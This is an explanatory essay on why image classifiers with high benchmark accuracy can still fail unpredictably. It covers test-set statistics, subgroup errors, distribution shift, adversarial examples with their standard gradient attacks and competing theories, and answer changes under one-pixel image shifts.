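# Why it is hard to predict what a task-specific neural network will do, even when its benchmark accuracy is high

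## What does a classifier's benchmark accuracy measure?

A task-specific neural network is a computer program that does one job in one domain, such as naming the object in a photograph or flagging a disease on an X-ray. The program is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable values, often millions of them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these values by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the program's answers mostly match the labels. People usually judge how well the network works by its accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of a fixed set of labelled test cases that it gets right. Even when this accuracy is very high, a user may be unable to tell which inputs the network will get wrong.

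*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a survey from a Stanford University research centre, notes that it can be hard to tell exactly how a task-specific neural network will respond to a given input, even though its task and its range of inputs and outputs are clear. The passage is about much broader models and uses task-specific networks as the easy case. Such a network may treat two inputs very differently although people perceive them as nearly the same. It may also behave differently on two subpopulations of the same data, such as people of different race or gender.

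Anyone with the network can run it to see what it does with an input, but only once they have that input. A hospital deciding whether to buy a network doesn't yet have next year's X-rays. When they arrive, running the network will produce an answer without any indication of whether it is right.

### Labels, scores and test sets

Most task-specific networks are classifiers. A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. The network computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each label and returns the label with the highest score. When there are only two labels, such as tumour and no tumour, developers often choose a threshold instead, and the system reports a tumour whenever the tumour score reaches it.

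Developers split their labelled examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the network, and a test set, which they keep out of training. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises most of the method in two lines: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." Developers keep the sets separate because a network with millions of adjustable values can memorise its training examples, and a good score on memorised examples would be poor evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

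A benchmark is a test of this kind that many teams share. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted to find out whether the projects it funded were making progress. It switched to concrete problems with public data and judged entries on examples the entrants had not seen. The best-known descendant is the ImageNet Challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won it by about 11 percentage points, which set off the rush into neural networks.

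For a test set of *n* inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracket contributes 1 if the classifier's answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. So accuracy measures agreement with the label on file. Usually that is the same thing as being right, but Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels, while each carries only one. The Challenge tried to make up for this by allowing five guesses per picture, which led to some odd marking. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" earn full credit. A list with two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign counts as an error, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

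### Four counts behind one figure

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but in most uses some errors are worse than others. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX is a regression formula, not a neural network, but errors are counted the same way for both. With the threshold at 10%, its results for 894 women were as follows.

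| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 10% or more (high risk) | 414 | 164 |
| Score below 10% (low risk) | 20 | 296 |

Accuracy is (414 + 296) / 894, or 79%. Sensitivity, the share of malignant tumours that the model flags, is 414/434, or 95%. Specificity, the share of benign tumours that it does not flag, is 296/460, or 64%. A model that missed 164 cancers and raised only 20 false alarms would also have an accuracy of 79%, but it would have very different consequences for patients. The 10% threshold reflects this difference, since choosing it means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one that treats a cancer.

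Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen malignant case than to a randomly chosen benign case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would therefore leave it unchanged, although following the model would then mean advising against major surgery for a woman who almost certainly has cancer.

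Accuracy also depends on how common the condition is. If 1% of patients have a disease, a program that labels every patient healthy has an accuracy of 99% and a sensitivity of zero.

### Too many inputs to check

Testing the classifier on every possible input would avoid these problems, but there are far too many inputs to test. A common input format for image networks is 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. An image therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images is $256^{150{,}528}$, or about $10^{362{,}500}$. A machine that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than $10^{27}$ of them.

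Nearly all of those images look like static, and no camera will ever produce them. Counting only pictures that somebody might actually submit may be fairer, though nobody has a definition that picks them out, and there would still be far too many to test. If each value in a single photograph can stay the same or move up or down by one level out of 256, there are already about $10^{71{,}800}$ near-copies, and no person could see the difference. A test on the original photograph covers exactly one of them. Someone who deliberately searches among near-copies, usually allowing slightly larger changes, can often find one that the network gets wrong. Such an input is called an adversarial example.

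### What 95% on 10,000 images supports

So testers sample, and sampling works much better than the size of the input space might suggest. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of 10,000 randomly drawn test images right. Write *p* for its true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right over an endless supply of images from the same source. Each test image then scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the variance of one such score is *p*(1 − *p*), here about 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The average of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of

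$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0475}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 of these standard deviations, or about 0.4 percentage points, to either side, so it runs from 94.6% to 95.4%. The calculation doesn't use the figure of $10^{362{,}500}$. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

The "95%" in the interval's name describes the procedure for computing it. If testers drew many new test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The interval's width typically shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many images (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*).

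Many real test sets are far smaller than 10,000. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. Among classification papers that used a test set, the median size was 500 images, and a quarter had 98 or fewer. With 500 images, an accuracy of 95% has a confidence interval of about 1.9 points either way. The median gap in accuracy between the best method and the runner-up was one point. Competing methods are tested on the same images and tend to get the same ones right, so this gap can't be compared directly with that interval. Even after allowing for the overlap, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that in 86% of the classification papers, there was more than a 5% chance that the claimed winner was no better than the runner-up.

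All of this holds for inputs "from the same source". Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify inferring a model's expected performance on new cases from its test score. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The test cases must be drawn independently from one fixed input distribution, meaning that each kind of input appears with a stable frequency. There must also be enough test cases.

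*New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two quantities separate names. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed items in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar items. NIST's examples are language models, whose answers can vary from one run to the next. An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, so its benchmark accuracy can be counted exactly, and the interval of 0.4 points describes the uncertainty in its generalized accuracy.

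A benchmark score applies to the population the test cases came from, which may differ from the one the network is used on. Developers usually make a test set by splitting one collection of data at random. This almost guarantees that the test cases resemble the training cases, but both may differ from the data the network receives in use. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and a different scanner, a different country or a later year can cause one. Medical statisticians therefore distinguish internal validation, on data from the same population as the training data, from external validation, on people from another place, period or setting. The ADNEX table above shows an external validation, because the developers built the model on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women came later, between 2015 and 2019. Most benchmark scores come from internal validation.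 For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the ranking of models carries over fairly well to other collections of images, but the absolute scores do not.

### What the average hides

Suppose there is no shift at all, and the interval is exactly right. Accuracy is still an average. If the data consist of groups, and group *g* makes up a share $w_g$ of the inputs and has accuracy $a_g$, then

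$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g w_g\, a_g.$$

If a group makes up 2% of the data, and a classifier gets 40% of that group and 96.1% of everything else right, its overall accuracy is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 96.1%, or about 95%. In a test set of 10,000 images, the group accounts for 200 images and 120 of the about 500 errors. Its error rate is 60%, about fifteen times the rate for the other images, yet the interval of 94.6% to 95.4% is still correct for overall accuracy.

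If a classifier gets 5% of all answers wrong, its accuracy on a group that makes up a share *w* of the data could be as low as 1 − 0.05/*w*. For a group that makes up a tenth of the data, that is 50%. If the group makes up 5% of the data or less, the classifier could be wrong on every member.

A tester who suspects such a group can compute the classifier's accuracy on it separately, provided that somebody recorded which examples belong to it. But a small group gives the tester little to base a decision on. In a test set of 500 images, a 2% group would have about ten. If the classifier gets four of those right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on the group runs from roughly 17% to 69%.

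Overall accuracy is an average weighted by each group's share of the test set, and those shares can differ where the classifier is used. If the classifier from the example were moved to a clinic where the difficult group makes up 30% of patients, its overall accuracy would fall to about 79%, even though its accuracy on each group would stay the same. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) describe the opposite case, using a program that classified faces by gender with 90% accuracy overall but misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. They note that testing it only on light-skinned faces would greatly increase its accuracy without any improvement in the program.

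### The rate of errors and their location

A classifier that scores 95% on 10,000 images misclassifies 500 of them. The score doesn't show which 500, and there are about $10^{860}$ ways to choose them. The accuracy is the same whether the errors are scattered among blurred and ambiguous images that would also make a person hesitate, or include every image from one type of scanner.

For some purposes, the error rate is enough. An insurer can set premiums from the share of houses that burn down each year without knowing which ones will, and a firm that sorts millions of letters can budget for misdirected post in the same way. But a doctor looking at one scan wants to know whether the classifier's answer for that scan is wrong, and the error rate over all scans is only a starting point for judging that.

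More testing of the same kind doesn't resolve uncertainty about individual predictions. A test set a hundred times larger would cut the interval from 0.4 points to 0.04, but the interval would still describe average accuracy. In their review of earlier work, André and colleagues also treat uncertainty about a model's performance as fundamentally different from uncertainty about an individual prediction.

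Whoever runs a benchmark test has a record of every answer, so they can see which images the classifier got wrong. Outsiders rarely see this record. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. Examining individual cases can reveal results that no one would expect from the average. In one study of breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six caught, and the researchers could not easily explain why.

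## Why can a change nobody can see flip a network's answer?

A network that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel a copy that nobody could tell from the original. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such copies for every network they studied and named them "adversarial examples".

For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier *f* answer *l*:

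$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here *m* is the number of pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, and $\|r\|_2$ is the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine that finds a good approximation. The routine worked on every image they tried. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, classified one set of photographs correctly but labelled all the altered versions "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

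The team ran more detailed tests on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. One network had a test error of only 1.6%, but changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image. Random noise almost twice as strong caused no errors on the same images.

Adversarial examples partly transfer between networks that have no training images in common, so quirks left over from each network's particular training examples don't seem to fully explain the errors. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. They built adversarial examples against one network, enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, and gave the results to the other. It got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

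### How an attack works

An attacker needs a limit, since anyone can change a network's answer by replacing a cat with a dog. The limit is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. In its most common form, it caps the change to each value separately, so an altered image *x′* is allowed if

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

With ε = 4/255, every colour value may move by up to four steps out of 255. Other budgets cap the total length of the change, $\|x'-x\|_2$. Both are rough substitutes for "people see no relevant change". On MNIST, where nearly every pixel is either ink or paper, researchers often allow ε = 0.25, which makes the change easy to see but leaves the digits readable.

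The attack itself reuses the machinery of training. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's scores are from the correct label. The training procedure computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each weight (adjustable value) moved a little, and then shifts the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a method with a single step:

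$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where *J* is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights and *y* is the correct label. Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up if that raises the loss and down if it doesn't. With ε = 0.25, this made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

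A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, and the gradient changes along the way. The stronger method, projected gradient descent or PGD, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

$\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any value that has left the budget back to the budget's edge. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker takes steps that lower the loss for that answer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 against a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The attack produced the chosen wrong class 99.6% of the time.

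Computing the gradient requires access to the network's weights. But adversarial examples that fool one network often fool others, so an attacker without access can train a similar network, create adversarial examples for it, and try them on the target.

### Small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but sit in tiny pockets scattered so densely that almost every image has one nearby. This suggests that the network computes a very irregular function. Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear.

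Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Its output is $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and a change η to the input moves the output by $w \cdot \eta$. If the attacker gives each $\eta_i$ the same sign as its weight $w_i$, every term in the sum is positive. With weights of average size *m* and a change of ε per input, the output moves by

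$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, *n* is 150,528. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and each value changes by one step, 1/255. The output then moves by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9. That is enough to move a two-label classifier that uses the usual logistic formula for confidence from 95% confidence in the right label to 95% confidence in the wrong one.

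Now suppose the signs are random. About half of the terms push the output up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the sum is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.015. The aligned change therefore moves the output about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times as far as a typical random change of the same size. To flip an answer held with 95% confidence, a random change would have to land more than 190 standard deviations from its average. The chance of that is below 1 in $10^{8000}$, so a tester who tried only random changes would conclude that the classifier was stable.

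The weight of 0.01 is an assumption. If training made the weights shrink in exact inverse proportion to the number of inputs, the aligned change would stop growing. But the ratio of $\sqrt{n}$ doesn't depend on the size of the weights, as long as they are about equal.

Real networks aren't linear, but most are linear in pieces. They are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so within any region where no unit switches on or off, the whole network is exactly linear. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use this to prove a version of the argument for such networks. Let the sign of the output Φ(*x*) decide between two labels. A step along the gradient flips the answer once its length exceeds

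$$\frac{|\Phi(x)|}{\|\nabla \Phi(x)\|},$$

provided that the step stays inside the linear region and doesn't reach inputs that really belong to the other class. A narrow margin or a steep slope makes the required step short. The proof doesn't establish that the regions around real photographs are large enough.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image steadily along the attack direction and plotted the network's scores, which followed nearly straight lines. Once the wrong label had the highest score, it kept it over a long stretch, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. They also combined twelve networks trained from different random starting points, to test whether the quirks of individual networks would average out. An attack on the whole group still succeeded 91.1% of the time.

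### Why random noise is a poor test

The contrast between aligned and random changes also appears in full-size networks. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) attacked ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet network, in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They found a small change that fooled the network for 94.2% of the images. For each of these images, they then tried 2,000 random changes, up to ten times as large as the one that had worked. Only 2.5% of the images had even one random change that caused an error.

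Their explanation starts from an input at distance *d* from a flat boundary between two labels. If a tester picks a random point within a radius *R* of that input, the probability of landing across the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

In high dimensions, nearly all random directions run almost parallel to the boundary, so even a long random step makes little progress towards it. The probability that a random direction points substantially towards the boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, *n*.

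The formula is right about the direction of the effect but not its size. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, and noise ten times as long as the attack, the upper bound on the chance of success is about 1 in 10 million per try, so 2,000 tries should almost never succeed. In the experiments, they succeeded on about 41% of the attackable images in a typical pair of CIFAR-10 classes. Either the real boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack often missed a closer error.

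If a network's answers stay the same when a tester adds random noise to images, that is very weak evidence that no other small change would cause an error. Training on noise also does little to prevent such errors. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly altered images, their one-step attack still fooled the networks 86% to 90% of the time.

### Errors close to almost every input

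Researchers have also studied whether high-dimensional space forces most inputs to be close to ones the classifier gets wrong, regardless of how the classifier works internally.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task in which the right answer is never in doubt. Every input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors when tested on 20 million new ones.

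Then they ran a gradient attack that could move only along the sphere, so every point it reached was a valid input with the same correct label, and the attack still found errors. On average, a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 from the nearest error, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The network therefore had an error near practically every test point, despite its perfect score on a test set of 20 million.

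For this task, Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that holds for any classifier. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function (not the network output from before). The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. The best way to keep errors far from everything else is to gather them in a cap around one pole, but a cap that covers 1% of the surface already reaches nearly to the equator. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises this to about 0.21.

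A network can avoid this limit only by making no errors at all. A simpler network, whose form suited the task, achieved this with unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, the same design made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were outside the correct range. The resulting mistakes cancelled out on typical inputs. The network still had adversarial examples, even though Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about $10^{-20}$, which is too low for any test set to detect.

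Judging by MNIST, images behave only partly like spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary trained network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a much safer classifier than the one training produced, so something else must explain why the trained network's errors were so close.

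### Patterns that people don't notice

One possible explanation, proposed by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), is that images contain patterns that really do predict the label but are so faint that a tiny change can reverse them. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor a visible pattern, such as ears, over an invisible one that works equally well.

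They defined this for tasks with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it goes with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

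A feature that meets the condition on the left but not the one on the right is useful and non-robust.

The experiment that made the proposal famous starts with the CIFAR-10 training set and an ordinary trained network. The researchers alter each image slightly so that the network gives a particular wrong answer, then replace the image's label with that answer. In one version, the wrong answer is always the next class on the list, so altered pictures of cats are labelled "deer". To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. The researchers train a new network on it and test that network on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

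The new network scored 43.7%. It would have scored about 10% if it had learned nothing, and close to zero if it had learned what people see, because it would then have called cats deer. Only the alteration connected the altered cats to real deer, so it must have contained something that helps to recognise real deer. This would also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar photographs would pick up many of the same faint patterns.

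Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill*. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too did well on the original test set. He regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from errors. This is plausible, because every label in that experiment is the answer the first network gives to the altered image, so the second network could partly be copying the first. *Robust Feature Leakage* suggests that the alterations may also carry traces of visible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that this can happen, but pointed out that in the version of the experiment with a fixed rule, the visible patterns point to the wrong answer and so can't produce the result.

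Nakkiran's reply went furthest, because he built adversarial examples that don't fit the proposal. His attack pushes an image towards a wrong answer on one network while pushing it towards the right answer on ten others trained on the same data. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with these images. The table compares the results with those of ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

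| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Produces the same wrong answer in a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the relabelled images: accuracy on true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Same network: accuracy on labels shifted by one class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Both attacks fool the target almost every time. But a network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to call cats deer, as a person would have, and learned very little about real deer. His alterations exploit accidents of one network. Even with ordinary PGD, the visible patterns had more influence than the faint ones in this setting, although the faint ones had more influence when he limited the length of the change instead.

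He also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, switched its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping the training early avoided this.

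Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile patterns were the only cause, and that the patterns would remain even if the accidents were fixed. That seems right, and Nakkiran's results also support the link between patterns and transfer, since a new network learned almost nothing from the attack that didn't transfer. It is still unclear whether the patterns are useful features at all. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises this doubt because researchers extract the patterns with networks trained on labels.

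### More features than dimensions

The most recent explanation concerns how a network stores information. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, and many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A list of *d* numbers has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other. A network can represent more features than that if the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, for instance, must distinguish the 1,000 ImageNet classes using a list of 512 numbers.

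Overlap has a cost. If feature *i* is active with strength $a_i$ and has direction $v_i$ (of length 1), then reading off feature *j* gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where *h* is the layer's list of numbers. The sum is interference from the other features. An ordinary image activates few features, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, each in whichever direction pushes $v_j \cdot h$ the desired way. This is the linear argument again, now applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

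Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. These networks pack in more features when fewer are active at a time, so the researchers could control superposition through the data. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Reducing vulnerability through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct targets, also reduced superposition.

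Their evidence from a real network, ResNet18, is weaker because they could not adjust its superposition or measure it directly. Instead, they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the internal numbers down into separate features, and used its reconstruction error as a stand-in for superposition. The error was lower for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18. They also found that PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as clean images did, as the explanation predicts.

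Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and worked out in advance what the attacks should look like. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. They could recompute the correct label after every change, so they knew when a flipped answer was an error. They made the network pass everything through a layer with fewer numbers than there are classes.

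PGD found almost exactly the predicted changes, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Close agreement was to be expected, because in such a simple network the predicted direction is just the gradient of the gap between two class scores, and PGD follows gradients. The transfer results are more informative. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. The transfer rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on all the networks.

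Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when the layer was as wide as the number of classes. But a network with a layer that wide can represent this task's rule exactly, and a network that gets the rule exactly right has no errors to find. The perfect network in the spheres experiment had no adversarial examples either. So this test can't distinguish the superposition explanation from the geometric one.

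Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two numbers for the ten classes, the overlap between class directions closely predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16. The close match thus came from a severely constrained network, which was only 59% accurate, compared with 89% for the wider one. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 when the researchers strengthened weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

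### Which explanations can be true together

Of the explanations above, only the idea of scattered pockets looks wrong for ordinary gradient attacks. Most of the others are compatible with each other. For example, the linear argument is about how small changes add up, and superposition is a proposal about which directions they add up in. This is why Stevinson and colleagues present their work as a refinement of the linear argument.

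Fragile patterns and superposition are harder to tell apart. If an attack towards "deer" works by adding faint patterns that real deer have, a new network should be able to learn about deer from the altered images. If it works by activating unrelated features that happen to overlap with "deer" in one network, it isn't obvious why another network could learn anything from those images. The relabelling experiment therefore seems to favour fragile patterns. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the overlapping features are themselves useful, so a new network could learn from them too, but they didn't test this.

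Elimadi (2026), an independent researcher, tries to connect the two in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* He used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features, and made 30 of them strong and 70 weak, so that a small change could wipe out the weak ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting he tried, including settings where ordinary training kept all 100. On this account, superposition falls because adversarial training removes fragile features, leaving the network fewer to store. But "fragile" here only means weak, and the network reconstructs its input instead of classifying anything, so it is an open question whether the same happens with the faint patterns in photographs.

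The main open question is how much each cause contributes in an ordinary image classifier. Gorton and Lewis couldn't vary superposition in ResNet18, and when Stevinson and colleagues varied it with a narrow layer, accuracy changed too. In the MNIST comparison, the trained network's errors were about five times closer to the images than geometry requires, and fragile patterns, overlapping features and overfitted labels could each account for some of that gap.

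## Do ordinary changes to a picture or a sentence also flip answers?

Ordinary changes to a picture or a sentence do flip a network's answers, though much less often than adversarial attacks, which deliberately search for changes that will. Random noise rarely flips answers, even when it is stronger than the changes an attack makes. Ordinary changes differ from random noise because they alter many parts of the input together. Turning a camera slightly moves every edge in the picture, and rewording a sentence changes whole words at once.

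### Moving a picture by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs each, using pairs of pictures that people can't tell apart. In one test, they cut a random square out of a photograph, then cut out a second square shifted one pixel diagonally. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels across, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. They did not search for shifts that would change the network's answer. The top answer still changed for roughly 5% to 14% of the cut-out squares and up to about 30% of the shrunken photographs.

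This is surprising because the networks were convolutional, so they scan the whole picture with the same small pattern detectors. If an object moves, the detectors' responses should move with it, and their total should stay the same. But to save computation, most such networks discard responses at several stages, for example by keeping only every second one. A detector that responds only when a wheel is exactly in its centre may then register the wheel at even positions and miss it at odd ones. In one of the networks, the stages together kept one position in 60 both horizontally and vertically, so the total is guaranteed to stay the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

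Engineers usually prevent this kind of error by blurring a signal before discarding some of its values. Azulay and Weiss use a small example to explain why that isn't enough here. Two rows of seven pixels each contain one bright pixel, in fourth place in the first row and third place in the second. Blurring both rows with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0). Both add up to 8, so the shift hasn't changed the total. But neural networks also contain units that block weak signals, and if the next unit passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. Networks with built-in blurring still changed their answer about 15% of the time when the photograph was an unfamiliar size.

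Developers routinely train on randomly placed crops, which could in principle make up for this, but it does so mainly for pictures that resemble the training images. Nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for instance, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. Azulay and Weiss scored each test photograph by its similarity to its ten nearest training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. So a tester can partly predict which inputs will be unstable. But a test set from the same collection reflects the same photographers' habits, so it will contain few of the unusual pictures on which the network is least stable.

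Newer networks are less likely to change their answer when a picture changes slightly. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving the crop within a larger photograph, so that one column of pixels disappeared at one edge and a new one appeared at the other. They measured how often a random shift changes the network's label, and how often at least one of the allowed shifts does. DINOv2, the most accurate network in their table, learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images.

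| Network | Accuracy | Label changes, random one-pixel shift | Label changes, worst one-pixel shift | Label changes, worst nine-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |

The paper's headline figure is much higher, with a one-pixel shift significantly changing the network's internal description of about 40% of images. Shifman and Weiss found which of 1,300 other pictures of the same class the network rated as most similar to each image, then counted the images for which the worst shift changed that match. A set of 1,300 golf ball pictures, for example, probably contains many near-ties, so this figure is weak evidence about wrong labels. The 2.4% rate of label changes is a better guide here. It adds modestly to the uncertainty for a network that already gets 16% of images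 wrong, but it means that some answers depend on a detail of framing that the photographer didn't notice.

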